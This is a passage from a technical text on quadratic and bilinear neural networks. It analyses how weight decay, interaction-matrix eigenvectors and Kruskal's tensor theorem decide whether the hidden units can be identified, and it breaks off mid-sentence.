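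The function f(x) = 4x₁² + x₂² has interaction matrix diag(4, 1). The table shows three networks that compute f, all with squared norm 5. Rotating the hidden units of the first network by 45 degrees gives the second.

| Hidden units | Their squared lengths | Responses to (1, 0) | Responses to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (0, 1) | 4, 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (√2, 1/√2), (−√2, 1/√2) | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
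| (1.63, 0), (−0.82, 0.71), (−0.82, −0.71) | 2.67, 1.17, 1.17 | 2.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

In the second network, one unit computes 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + ½x₂² and the other computes 2x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + ½x₂². Each contains an interaction between the two inputs that the function doesn't have. The interaction terms cancel in the sum, as in the rotated linear network.

With two hidden units, a vector (a, b) can be one of them exactly when a²/4 + b² = 1. This ellipse has points in every direction from the origin, so a hidden unit can point in any direction in some network that computes f at the same norm. With three or more units, points inside the ellipse are possible too. The lengths of the units are also undetermined. In a network with h units, some rotation makes all the squared lengths equal to 5/h, and another makes all but two of the units zero. The weights have as many free directions as in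 one hidden layer of a linear network with the same width and rank.

The similarity matrix of the squared hidden responses isn't fixed either. Before squaring, the hidden vectors Wx and Wx′ have the inner product xᵀMx′, which depends only on the function, as in a linear network at minimum norm. After squaring, the inner product also depends on the choice of W. In the first network of the table, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the responses (4, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. In the second, they produce (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5), which are parallel. If we compare the two inputs by the angle between their squared responses, they are unrelated in the first network and the same, up to scale, in the second.

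Squares are a special case among powers. In *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025) study networks whose units raise w·x to a power d and whose output weights are trained. When d is 3 or more and the network is narrow enough, almost all weight settings can be reordered and rescaled, but not otherwise changed, without changing the function. Three combinations of sizes are exceptions. With cubes and 10 inputs, the result holds for up to 21 hidden units. With squares, the rotations remain at any width of two or more units.

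### Positive and negative output weights

With both signs present, replacing W by GW leaves M unchanged if GᵀSG = S. For p positive and q negative signs, these matrices G form the pseudo-orthogonal group O(p, q). Arjevani and colleagues show that when the rank of M equals the number of hidden units, any two weight settings that have the same signs and compute the same function are related by a matrix in this group.

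The group contains the rotations among the positive units and the rotations among the negative ones. It also contains hyperbolic changes, which mix a positive unit w₊ with a negative unit w₋:

w₊ → cosh(t)w₊ + sinh(t)w₋, w₋ → sinh(t)w₊ + cosh(t)w₋.

The difference between the two squares stays the same because cosh²t − sinh²t = 1. The squared norm generally changes, so here the penalty does favor some equivalent weights over others.

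The function 2x₁x₂ is the simplest example. For any t,

2x₁x₂ = ½(eᵗx₁ + e⁻ᵗx₂)² − ½(eᵗx₁ − e⁻ᵗx₂)².

The positive unit is (eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ)/√2 and the negative one is (eᵗ, −e⁻ᵗ)/√2. Their total squared norm is e²ᵗ + e⁻²ᵗ = 2cosh(2t), which has its minimum of 2 at t = 0, where the units are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. At t = 1 the squared norm is 7.52 and the units are about (1.92, 0.26) and (1.92, −0.26), so both look like detectors of x₁. On the input (1, 0), each responds with about 3.69, and the two responses cancel. At t = 0 the responses to the same input also cancel, but each is 0.5.

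The same thing happens in general. Let P be the sum of wwᵀ over the positive units and N the same sum over the negative units, so that M = P − N and ‖W‖² = tr P + tr N. If u is an eigenvector of M of length one with eigenvalue μ, then

|μ| = |uᵀPu − uᵀNu| ≤ uᵀPu + uᵀNu.

Summing this inequality over a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors gives the sum of the |μ| on the left, which is the nuclear norm of M, and ‖W‖² on the right. So ‖W‖² is never smaller than the nuclear norm of M.

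Equality requires one of the two terms on the right to be zero for each eigenvector. Negative units must be perpendicular to every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, and positive units to every eigenvector with a negative one. Both kinds must be perpendicular to the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, so each positive unit is perpendicular to each negative unit. This condition is also sufficient, because if P and N act on perpendicular spaces, the eigenvalues of M are those of P together with those of −N.

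Some weight setting always reaches the bound. A network that computes M must have at least as many positive units as M has positive eigenvalues, and likewise for negative ones, so it has enough units of each sign to include a unit √|μ|·u for each nonzero eigenvalue μ. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) uses the triangle inequality for the nuclear norm to prove the same equality for networks with at least as many units of each sign as inputs. The minimum sum of squared weights is therefore the nuclear norm of M, whereas in the two-layer linear network it is twice the nuclear norm.

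At the minimum, P is the positive part of M and N is minus its negative part, so the function determines both. Units with the same output sign can still be rotated among themselves without changing the function or the penalty. For 4x₁² + x₂² − 3x₃², a minimum-norm network with two positive units and one negative unit must have (0, 0, √3) as its negative unit, up to sign, but its positive units can be any pair that represents 4x₁² + x₂². For 2x₁x₂, the network has only one unit of each sign, so the function and the penalty determine both units up to sign.

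Gradient flow with weight decay moves towards this arrangement at a rate that doesn't depend on the loss. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to M. Without decay, wᵢ moves at the rate −2sᵢGwᵢ, so the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ changes at the rate

−2(sᵢ + sⱼ)wᵢᵀGwⱼ.

When units i and j have output weights of opposite sign, the loss gradient does not change wᵢ·wⱼ. Weight decay of strength κ adds −2κwᵢ·wⱼ to the rate of change of this inner product, so it shrinks exactly as e^(−2κt), as does the imbalance of a linear network.

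### Training as the recovery of a matrix

Since the penalty depends only on the function at a minimum-norm point, one can study training as a problem about M alone. Erba and colleagues do this for networks whose output weights all equal one. They draw inputs with d independent Gaussian coordinates and take the labels from a teacher, a second quadratic network with m* hidden units. The student, which is the network in training, has m hidden units. (They also subtract each unit's average response and divide the output by √m, which doesn't affect the argument.)

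A label without noise is xᵀM*x, where M* is the teacher's interaction matrix. This is a weighted sum of the entries of M*, so each example supplies one linear equation about an unknown matrix. Recovering a matrix from such equations is called matrix sensing. Because λ‖W‖² equals λ tr M, training the student comes down to minimising

the sum of (y − xᵀMx)² over the examples, plus λ tr M,

over all symmetric matrices M without negative eigenvalues. For these matrices the trace is the nuclear norm. The problem is convex, although the original problem in W is not.

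The translation works only if the student has at least as many hidden units as inputs, because only then can WᵀW be any matrix without negative eigenvalues. A narrower student can represent only matrices of rank at most m, and these don't form a convex set. The results still apply if the solution of the convex problem has rank at most m. Otherwise training may end at different functions. Arjevani and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with three hidden units and trainable output weights on a target with five inputs and eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5. The networks ended close to four of the six minima allowed by the researchers' theory.

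Above the width limit, m no longer appears in the problem for M. A student with ten times as many hidden units as inputs learns the same function as one with equal numbers of each, if the decay strength is adjusted for the division by √m. The extra units allow more rotations but do not let the student represent any more functions.

Erba and colleagues derive formulas for the training loss, the test error and the distribution of the singular values of W. The formulas are exact in the limit of large d, with the two widths proportional to d and the number of examples n proportional to d². Rotating the hidden units changes none of these quantities, so the formulas hold at every minimum. Erba and colleagues tested the formulas by running plain gradient descent with d = 300 inputs, a teacher with 60 hidden units and noiseless labels. The measured test errors closely followed the predicted curve,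 even where the error was very small. This is strong evidence that the formulas also describe networks of moderate size, though only for random inputs and a teacher that the student can represent.

The decay also helps the student find the right function. In the noiseless case with very weak decay, the test error for a teacher much narrower than its input depends only on the ratio n/(m*d). The formula gives these values, where an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average label:

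| Examples n | Test error |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 m*d | 1 |
| m*d | 0.89 |
| 2m*d | 0.31 |
| 3m*d or more | 0 |

An interaction matrix of small rank m* has about m*d free parameters, and exact recovery takes about three examples per parameter. With 1,000 inputs and 10 teacher units, recovery takes roughly 30,000 examples, even though the student has at least a million weights.

At that point the data alone don't determine the function. According to another of the paper's formulas, only one matrix without negative eigenvalues fits all the examples once there are about 255,000 of them in this case. Between 30,000 and 255,000 examples, infinitely many such matrices fit the training data perfectly, and the one with the smallest trace is the teacher's. Here weight decay chooses the correct function but leaves the hidden units undetermined.

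The singular values of W are safer to study than its rows, because their squares are the eigenvalues of M and so describe the function rather than the choice of coordinates. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the same translation for teachers whose i-th eigenvalue falls off as i^(−γ). They relate the learned singular values to underfitting and to fitting noise, and predict how the error falls with more data. For γ = 1, in one regime with weak weight decay and noisy labels, the error falls as the square root of d/n until the network starts to fit the noise. Their calculations extend the formulas beyond the range where anyone has proved them, but agree well with their numerical experiments.

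### Why gradient descent finds the minimum

Convexity in M doesn't by itself rule out bad local minima in W. Arjevani and colleagues prove that a network with trained output weights and no penalty has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many hidden units as inputs and the loss is smooth and convex in M. This means that from any starting point, some path leads towards the lowest value of the loss without ever going up. They also show that bad local minima can still exist. If all incoming weights are zero, all output weights are negative and the target is positive, every small change either leaves the output unchanged or makes it negative, which raises the loss. A path out exists, but the loss stays constant along the first part of it.

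Erba and colleagues cite this theorem to support their claim that their own problem has no bad local minima. The theorem concerns a different network, but the claim is correct, and the rotations give a short proof. Let F(M) be the loss plus λ tr M, let W be a local minimum, and let G be the gradient of F at M = WᵀW. Then WG = 0. If the hidden units' weight vectors span the input space, G is zero, so M minimises the convex function F.

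If they don't span it, the network has more units than it needs, and some rotation turns one unit into zero without changing M or the penalty. Giving that unit the small weights εv adds ε²vvᵀ to M and changes F by about ε²vᵀGv. At a local minimum this can't be negative for any v. For any other allowed matrix M′, convexity gives

F(M′) ≥ F(M) + tr(GM′) − tr(GM).

The last term is zero because WG = 0, and tr(GM′) is not negative because neither G nor M′ has a negative eigenvalue. So M is a global minimum. The argument also works for mixed signs if the network has at least as many units of each sign as inputs.

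The freedom that makes the hidden units arbitrary thus helps training, because a unit can be freed up wherever one is needed. Du and Lee give a similar intuition in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (2018). They suggest that extra units create a large continuous set of optimal solutions, which makes it easier for a local search to reach one.

### Zero test error with different hidden units

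When the student's test error is zero, its interaction matrix equals the teacher's, but its hidden units may differ. If the teacher has two or more linearly independent units, rotating them gives another teacher that assigns the same label to every possible input. More data or a better training method wouldn't help, because any method that uses only inputs and labels gets the same information from both teachers. For example, if a student has learned 4x₁² + x₂² perfectly, we can't tell from it whether its teacher used the first pair of units in the table or the second.

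A teacher with a single unit w is an exception, because M = wwᵀ and every unit of a perfect student is therefore a multiple of w. As with parallel ReLU copies, the function determines the units' direction but not how the magnitude is divided among them.

For larger teachers, the starting weights determine the rotation, as they do in a linear network under plain gradient descent. For the loss ‖WᵀW − diag(4, 1)‖², a student that starts from a small multiple of the identity ends at (2, 0) and (0, 1). A student that starts from the same multiple of a 45-degree rotation ends at the second pair in the table.

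Li, Ma and Zhang (2019), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, use such a start, a small multiple of an arbitrary rotation or reflection, but no weight decay. They prove that a variant of gradient descent still comes close to the function of a narrow teacher, using a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. A low-rank interaction matrix in a trained quadratic network therefore does not prove that weight decay produced it.

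The function determines the eigenvectors of M when the eigenvalues differ. Computing them recovers the teacher's units if those units are perpendicular and have different lengths. But in the main example of Erba and colleagues, the teacher's weights can be independent Gaussian numbers. A rotated teacher is then as likely as the original, so each teacher unit is a random mixture of the eigenvectors. If the output weights are trained too, the penalty favours eigenvectors as hidden units, but that wouldn't recover this teacher's units.

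Penalising absolute values instead of squares would single out a pair of units, as it did in the linear network with one input. Among two-unit networks for 4x₁² + x₂², the sum of the absolute values of the weights is 3 for the units (2, 0) and (0, 1) and 4.24 for the pair rotated by 45 degrees, and no rotation gives a sum below 3. The penalty would select the unrotated pair even if the teacher had used the rotated one.

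## Quadratic networks with trained output weights: hidden units become eigenvectors

If training also adjusts the output weights of a quadratic network, ordinary weight decay no longer treats all rotations of its hidden units alike. The network now computes

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)² + … + a_h(w_h·x)²,

and the penalty is the sum of aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖² over all units. For a given function, this sum is smallest when the hidden units point along the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix M.

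### The cost of one unit

A unit's contribution is c = a‖w‖². Doubling the length of w and dividing a by 4 changes neither the contribution nor the direction of the unit, so the first step is to find the cheapest way to divide c between the two layers. Write s for ‖w‖². Then a = c/s and the unit's penalty is s + c²/s², which is smallest when s³ = 2c². At that point ‖w‖² = 2a², and the penalty is

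(3/2)·2^(1/3)·|c|^(2/3) ≈ 1.89 |c|^(2/3).

Bartan and Pilanci (2021) derive the same penalty in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*. For example, a unit with a = 1 and ‖w‖² = 4 has a penalty of 5, and rescaling a and w without changing the unit's output can lower it to a minimum of 4.76.

The power is 2/3 because multiplying all of a quadratic unit's weights by t multiplies its penalty by t² and its contribution by t³. With a ReLU unit, both grow as t², which is why splitting it into parallel copies left the total penalty unchanged. Splitting a quadratic unit increases the penalty. Two parallel quadratic units that contribute 2 each have a total penalty of 6, compared with 4.76 for a single unit that contributes 4.

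Gradient flow with weight decay moves each unit towards the best division at the same rate as in a linear network. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. Without decay, a changes at the rate −wᵀGw and w at the rate −2aGw, so ‖w‖² changes twice as fast as a² and the difference ‖w‖² − 2a² stays constant. With decay of strength κ, this difference shrinks as e^(−2κt).

### Why eigenvectors are cheapest

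Rescaling individual hidden units, reordering them and flipping their signs reaches only a small part of the fibre. Networks with quite different hidden units can compute the same function, so we have to compare their penalties too.

Suppose first that all output weights are positive. Then M = VᵀV, where V is the matrix with rows vᵢ = √aᵢ·wᵢ, and the contributions cᵢ = ‖vᵢ‖² are the diagonal entries of VVᵀ. Rotating V changes the individual contributions but leaves M and their sum, the trace of M, unchanged. With fixed outputs, the penalty was this sum, so rotating V did not affect it. With trained outputs, the penalty adds up the 2/3 powers of the contributions, and for a fixed sum of contributions, that total is smaller when the contributions are more unequal.

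Schur's theorem limits how unequal they can be. The matrix VVᵀ equals QDQᵀ, where Q is a rotation or reflection and D is diagonal. The entries μ₁ to μ_h of D are the nonzero eigenvalues of M, followed by zeros if there are spare units. Therefore

cᵢ = Qᵢ₁²μ₁ + … + Qᵢₕ²μₕ.

The squared entries in each row of Q add up to one, so every contribution is a weighted average of eigenvalues. Since the 2/3 power is concave,

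cᵢ^(2/3) ≥ Qᵢ₁²μ₁^(2/3) + … + Qᵢₕ²μₕ^(2/3).

The squared entries in each column also add up to one. Summing over the units therefore gives

c₁^(2/3) + … + c_h^(2/3) ≥ μ₁^(2/3) + … + μₕ^(2/3).

Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016), in *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms*, use the same inequality as a lemma about matrix factors.

The 2/3 power is strictly concave, so the two sides are equal only if each unit averages over eigenvalues that are all the same. Then VVᵀ is diagonal, so the units are perpendicular. Since MVᵀ = Vᵀ(VVᵀ), each unit is also an eigenvector of M. If the nonzero eigenvalues are distinct, each eigenvector corresponds to exactly one unit and any spare units are zero. The function and the penalty together then determine the units up to sign and order. When eigenvalues coincide, as in x₁² + x₂², the penalty is the same for every perpendicular pair.

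For 4x₁² + x₂², the eigenvector units contribute 4 and 1, with a penalty of 6.65. A 45-degree rotation makes both units contribute 2.5 and raises the penalty to 6.96.

At the minimum, the penalty is 1.89 times the sum of the 2/3 powers of the eigenvalues. This is the Schatten-2/3 penalty, as in a linear network with three layers, because M = Wᵀ·diag(a)·W is also a product of three matrices. The constant differs because W appears twice in the product but only once in the penalty.

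### Output weights of both signs

Negative output weights can appear even when M has no negative eigenvalues, since 4x₁² is also 5x₁² − x₁², but they never lower the minimum. *A novel variational form of the Schatten-p quasi-norm* (Giampouras, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any p between 0 and 1 and any way of writing a matrix as a sum of terms uᵢvᵢᵀ, the sum of (‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖)^p is at least the sum of the p-th powers of the matrix's singular values. The proof adds one term at a time and uses a theorem from the 1970s, which shows that certain concave functions of singular values are no larger for a sum of two matrices than their total for the two matrices separately.

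Taking uᵢ = aᵢwᵢ, vᵢ = wᵢ and p = 2/3 gives the bound for quadratic networks, because the singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Units along the eigenvectors reach the bound. The theorem does not prove that only these units reach it, but a short additional argument does.

As in the last section, M = P − N, where P collects the positive units and N the negative ones. Subtracting N cannot raise any eigenvalue, so the k-th largest eigenvalue of P is at least that of M. Likewise, the k-th largest eigenvalue of N is at least that of −M. If the penalty reaches the bound, the nonzero eigenvalues of P are the positive eigenvalues of M, and those of N are the absolute values of the negative ones. The traces of P and N then add up to the nuclear norm of M, which the last section showed happens only when P and N are the positive and negative parts of M. The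 argument for positive outputs then applies to each part separately.

So every unit of a minimum-norm network is an eigenvector of M, whatever the signs, and if the nonzero eigenvalues are distinct, M identifies all the units. For 4x₁² + x₂² − 3x₃², the two positive units were free to rotate when the output weights were fixed, but with trained output weights each of the three units responds to a single input.

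### How strongly the penalty prefers eigenvectors

The two networks for 4x₁² + x₂² fit the data equally well, so their training objectives differ only in the weight decay term. This term is λ/2 times the squared norm, which differs by less than 5 per cent between the networks. At λ = 0.01, the objectives differ by about 0.0016.

The preference is also slow to take effect. Consider two positive units close to the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues μ₁ and μ₂, and suppose the decay κ is weak enough that the function hardly changes. Under gradient flow, the angle between the units and the eigenvectors then shrinks as e^(−rκt), with

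r = (μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₂^(−1/3) − μ₁^(−1/3)) / (μ₁μ₂^(−1/3) + μ₂μ₁^(−1/3)).

Both factors in the numerator go to zero as the eigenvalues approach each other, so alignment is very slow when the eigenvalues are similar. The table compares two functions at κ = 0.01.

| Function | r | Time for the angle to fall by a factor of e |
|---|---|---|
| 4x₁² + x₂² | 0.24 | 420 |
| 4x₁² + 3x₂² | 0.014 | 7,400 |

The imbalance between a unit's incoming and output weights falls by the same factor in a time of 50, so a trained network can satisfy ‖w‖² = 2a² almost exactly while its units still mix the eigenvectors.

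The linear autoencoder with unequal decay aligned slowly for a similar reason, but its aligning force was proportional to the square of the decay strength. Here the force is proportional to the decay strength itself, so weakening the decay slows alignment less.

AdamW may even have the opposite effect from an L2 penalty. In a network with one input, the simplified analysis used earlier for linear networks implies that AdamW gives all active units the same |a| and the same ‖w‖, and so divides the function equally among them, whereas the L2 penalty is lowest when one unit computes the whole function. The units of a quadratic network trained with AdamW are therefore not guaranteed to become eigenvectors, and one would have to measure how close they come.

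### Three penalties and the units they allow

Bartan and Pilanci also study a penalty on cubes, |a|³ + ‖w‖³. Multiplying all of a unit's weights by t multiplies both this penalty and the unit's contribution by t³, so the smallest penalty for a given c is proportional to |c|. The table compares it with ordinary weight decay and with weight decay at fixed outputs. The last two columns give the penalty for 4x₁² + x₂².

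| Penalty | Cost of a unit | Rotation among units of the same sign | Eigenvector units | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖², outputs fixed at ±1 | \|c\| | free | 5 | 5 |
| a² + ‖w‖² | 1.89 \|c\|^(2/3) | raises the cost if eigenvalues differ | 6.65 | 6.96 |
| \|a\|³ + ‖w‖³ | 1.89 \|c\| | free | 9.45 | 9.45 |

For rotations in the last two rows, the output weights and lengths readjust so that each unit has its cheapest division.

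The derivation of the eigenvectors used only strict concavity, so a penalty proportional to any power of a unit's contribution between 0 and 1 leads to the same units. Abdeljawad and Grohs (2021), in *Integral representations of shallow neural network with Rectified Power Unit activation function*, study units that raise the output of a ReLU to the power p, with the penalty ‖w‖² + |a|^(2/p). The smallest penalty for a unit with contribution c is then proportional to |c|^(1/p). For units that compute ordinary squares, p = 2, so the penalty is ‖w‖² + |a| and its smallest value is 2√|c|. For 4x₁² + x₂², the eigenvector network again has the smaller total penalty, 6 compared with 6.32 for the other network.

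The penalty a⁴ + ‖w‖⁴ reverses the order. It becomes proportional to |c|^(4/3), which favours equal contributions, so the penalty for the rotated pair is about 8 per cent lower than for the eigenvectors. The eigenvector units therefore remain optimal under some changes of penalty but not all. Anyone who interprets them as meaningful needs a reason why penalising squares suits the task better than penalising cubes or fourth powers.

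The power also affects the function the network learns. Take the loss ½‖M − Φ‖² with Φ = diag(4, 1) and λ = 1. With fixed positive output weights, weight decay subtracts 0.5 from both eigenvalues and gives diag(3.5, 0.5). With trained output weights, the best solution is about diag(3.59, 0), so the larger eigenvalue shrinks less but the smaller one becomes zero. Shang and colleagues see the nuclear norm's equal shrinkage as a weakness because it penalises large singular values too much. They prefer powers below one because these approximate the rank more closely.

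For this loss, the optimal network drops every eigenvalue of Φ below √2·λ^(3/4). Just above that threshold, it keeps half the eigenvalue, so a direction disappears abruptly, as in linear networks with two or more hidden layers.

### Easy to find or easy to identify

The power that identifies the units also makes the best function harder to find. When the output weights are fixed, a spare unit at zero can always grow if that improves the fit. When they are trained, giving the unit small weights of size ε changes the loss by order ε³ but adds a penalty of order ε². A unit at zero therefore stays there, and the network with all weights zero is always a local minimum.

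Bartan and Pilanci prove the stronger result that finding the best quadratic network under weight decay is NP-hard in the limit of very weak decay, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. They construct a data set for which the contributions must add up to 1. The network with the smallest penalty then has a single unit, provided that one unit can fit all the examples. Fitting the examples forces each weight of that unit to be 1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. The unit can fit one more example only if the signs can be chosen so that a list of integers, each added or subtracted, gives a total of a certain size. Deciding whether such signs exist is a form of the subset sum problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

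The hardness lies in choosing M. Once M is known, an eigendecomposition finds the cheapest units quickly.

The cubic penalty avoids the problem. With this penalty, training amounts to minimising the loss plus a multiple of the nuclear norm of M over all symmetric matrices, which is a convex problem if the loss is convex in the network's outputs. Bartan and Pilanci solve this problem and use the rescaled eigenvectors of the solution as hidden units. The number of units is the rank of M, which is at most the number of inputs. In one of their tests, with 100 examples, 10 inputs and labels from a teacher with 10 units, stochastic gradient descent ended in local minima from some starting points, while the convex program found the global minimum.

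Their networks have eigenvector units too, but only because the algorithm takes them from an eigendecomposition. Any rotation among units of the same sign would give the same function at the same cubic cost. (Another construction in the paper combines M with an arbitrary matrix to produce what it describes as infinitely many optimal networks. These do compute the same function, but they generally cost more. For M = diag(4, 1), the sum of |c| over their units is 9.5, compared with 5 at the minimum.)

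When units compute a general quadratic polynomial of w·x, including a linear term, they depend even more on the algorithm. Bartan and Pilanci require each incoming vector to have length one and penalise the absolute values of the output weights. They again solve a convex problem, but the eigenvectors of its solution usually violate the length requirement, so their procedure repeatedly picks two vectors and mixes them until one of the results meets the requirement. The final units need not be perpendicular, and they can change with the choice of pair and the order of the steps, even though the function and the penalty stay the same.

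In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) extend this method to networks that must resist small malicious changes to their inputs. They cite greater interpretability and reproducibility as advantages of convex training. Convex training removes the dependence on starting weights and learning rates, but two people who solve the same problem may still get different hidden units if they extract them in a different order.

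### Eigenvectors of a function with other parts

Weight decay on both layers does identify the units, but they may have nothing to do with how the function came about. Suppose that someone builds a function from two features of equal strength, the first input and the average direction of both inputs:

f(x) = x₁² + ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)².

The two features lie at angles of 0 and 45 degrees. The interaction matrix has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), with eigenvalues 1.71 and 0.29 and eigenvectors at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees. A network that uses the original features has a squared norm of 3.78, and one that uses the eigenvectors has a squared norm of 3.53. At the minimum norm, one hidden unit therefore lies halfway between the two features, and the other is perpendicular to the first.

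The hidden units respond differently from the features. For the input (1, −1)/√2, the second feature is zero and the first contributes 0.5 to the output, but in the minimum-norm network both units respond and each adds 0.25. Neither unit detects x₁ or x₁ + x₂, even though the network computes the function exactly and its units are fully determined.

As with the teachers in the last section, more data can't correct this, because both pairs of features give the same labels. A second output that combines the same features in different proportions can supply the missing information, as the next section explains.

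The penalty recovers the original features when they are perpendicular and have different strengths, but nearly perpendicular is not enough. For two features of equal strength at 0 and 80 degrees, the eigenvectors lie at 40 and 130 degrees, so each is at least 40 degrees from both features. If the first feature is four times as strong as the second, the eigenvectors lie at about 3 and 93 degrees, so the unit nearest the stronger feature is about 3 degrees from it and the unit nearest the weaker feature is about 13 degrees from it.

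## Bilinear layers with several outputs: hidden units and eigenvectors compared

A bilinear layer replaces each square (w·x)² with a product of two linear functions. Hidden unit i has two incoming vectors, wᵢ and vᵢ, and an outgoing vector pᵢ with one entry per output. The layer computes

y = p₁(w₁·x)(v₁·x) + … + p_h(w_h·x)(v_h·x).

Most current language models use a relative of this layer, the gated linear unit, which passes one of the two factors through a nonlinear function before multiplying. Without that function, each output k is a quadratic xᵀMₖx with its own interaction matrix. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing the function worsens performance only slightly. In the paper's small transformers, the standard gated layer needed 6 per cent fewer passes through the data to reach the same loss, but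 the two designs had almost the same loss after equal training time.

Stacking the interaction matrices gives a third-order tensor, an array of numbers with three indices. Each hidden unit adds one term pᵢ ⊗ wᵢ ⊗ vᵢ, in which every entry is a product of one entry from each vector. Swapping wᵢ and vᵢ changes the tensor but not the function, because xⱼxₗ = xₗxⱼ, so we have to average each tensor with its swapped copy before comparing layers. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when these symmetrised tensors are equal (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026, *When Are Two Networks the Same?*).

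### What a second output adds

With a single output, the features x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/√2 could not be recovered, and the minimum-norm units lay at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees instead. Now let a second output use the same two features in different proportions. With w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1)/√2, take

M₁ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ, M₂ = 2w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ.

Subtraction returns both features:

M₂ − M₁ = w₁w₁ᵀ, 2M₁ − M₂ = w₂w₂ᵀ.

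These combinations can be found from the two matrices alone by computing the determinant of M₂ − tM₁, which is ½(1 − t)(2 − t). It is zero at t = 1 and t = 2, the only values for which the combination is a multiple of a single square. Equivalently, w₁ and w₂ are the eigenvectors of M₂M₁⁻¹, with eigenvalues 2 and 1. Each eigenvalue is the ratio of the feature's coefficient in the second output to its coefficient in the first.

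Suppose there are only two hidden units and both are squares, so that v = w. Each unit's square must then be a combination of M₁ and M₂, so every such network has units along w₁ and w₂. The function alone determines these directions, and weight decay only sets the scales. Using a penalty on cubes or fourth powers instead would change only the scales, whereas with one output the choice of penalty determined whether the units were eigenvectors.

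The method works only if the two ratios differ. If M₂ were 3M₁, the second output would add no information. If M₂ were 1.01w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ, the difference M₂ − M₁ would be only 0.01w₁w₁ᵀ, and a small error in the learned matrices could be larger than this difference.

### Kruskal's condition

Kruskal proved a general theorem of this kind in 1977. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest k for which every k of them are linearly independent. Suppose a tensor is a sum of r terms pᵢ ⊗ wᵢ ⊗ vᵢ, and the lists of p's, w's and v's have Kruskal ranks k_P, k_W and k_V. If

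k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2r + 2,

then no other set of r terms gives the same tensor, apart from changes of order and scale. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, contrasts this with matrices, where a sum of two or more such terms is never unique. That is why the linear networks always kept a rotation. In the two-output example, all three Kruskal ranks are 2 and r is 2, so the condition just holds.

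However, the theorem compares ways of writing one tensor, and the function determines only the symmetrised tensor. A bilinear layer can use this extra room. The same two outputs also come from a layer with the units

(w₁·x)² and (w₁·x)² − (w₂·x)² = ((w₁ + w₂)·x)((w₁ − w₂)·x),

where the first output is twice the first unit minus the second, and the second output is three times the first unit minus the second. This layer also has two units, but one of them is a product that responds to neither feature alone.

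The two layers differ in their weight decay penalty. A bilinear unit with strength c = ‖p‖‖w‖‖v‖ has penalty ‖p‖² + ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². For a given c, the smallest possible penalty is 3c^(2/3), reached when the three norms are equal. The layer with two squares has a penalty of 8.91, and the alternative has 11.82. No other two-unit layer for these outputs has a penalty below 8.91, so the function and penalty together recover the original features here, although the function alone does not.

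Applying Kruskal's theorem to the symmetrised tensor doesn't help. Symmetrising turns each product unit into two terms, ½p ⊗ w ⊗ v and ½p ⊗ v ⊗ w, that share the outgoing vector p. The list of outgoing vectors then contains parallel vectors, so its Kruskal rank is 1. Landsberg (2009) points out in *Kruskal's theorem* that the theorem's condition can hold only if all three Kruskal ranks are at least 2. When two terms share a factor, recovering them from their sum is a matrix factorisation problem, which has many solutions.

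For narrow layers, a lemma in Rhodes's proof avoids the difficulty. If all 2r incoming vectors are linearly independent and no two outgoing vectors are parallel, the lemma implies that the function determines each unit's outgoing direction and the plane that w and v span. The quadratic (w·x)(v·x) factors in only one way within that plane, so w and v are determined too, up to scale and order. This argument requires at least twice as many inputs as hidden units.

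Trained layers are usually much wider. One of the language models that Pearce and colleagues studied has layers with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units. Even without the problem of symmetry, Kruskal's condition could guarantee uniqueness for at most 767 units, by Landsberg's limit of 3a/2 − 1 for three dimensions of equal size a. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) proves uniqueness in some cases that the condition does not cover.

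Counting parameters shows when a layer's function typically does not determine its hidden units. With d inputs and K outputs, the function has Kd(d + 1)/2 coefficients. Each bilinear unit has K + 2d weights, or K + 2d − 2 effective weights after allowing for rescaling. If the r units together have more effective weights than the function has coefficients, a typical layer belongs to a continuous family that computes the same function with different units. In the two-output example, two bilinear units have 8 effective weights for 6 coefficients, which leaves two degrees of freedom. Two squares have exactly 6 effective weights, but with a third square the weights would again outnumber the coefficients. For the language model's layer, the count guarantees such families only above about 43,800 units. The layer has 2,048, so its function may well determine the hidden units, but neither the count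 nor Kruskal's theorem shows whether it does.

### When a product unit is cheaper than eigenvectors

In quadratic networks with one output, weight decay turned the units into eigenvectors. In a bilinear layer it often doesn't. The function x₁x₂ needs only one unit, with w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and outgoing weight 1, and its penalty is 3. Its interaction matrix has eigenvalues ½ and −½, which give

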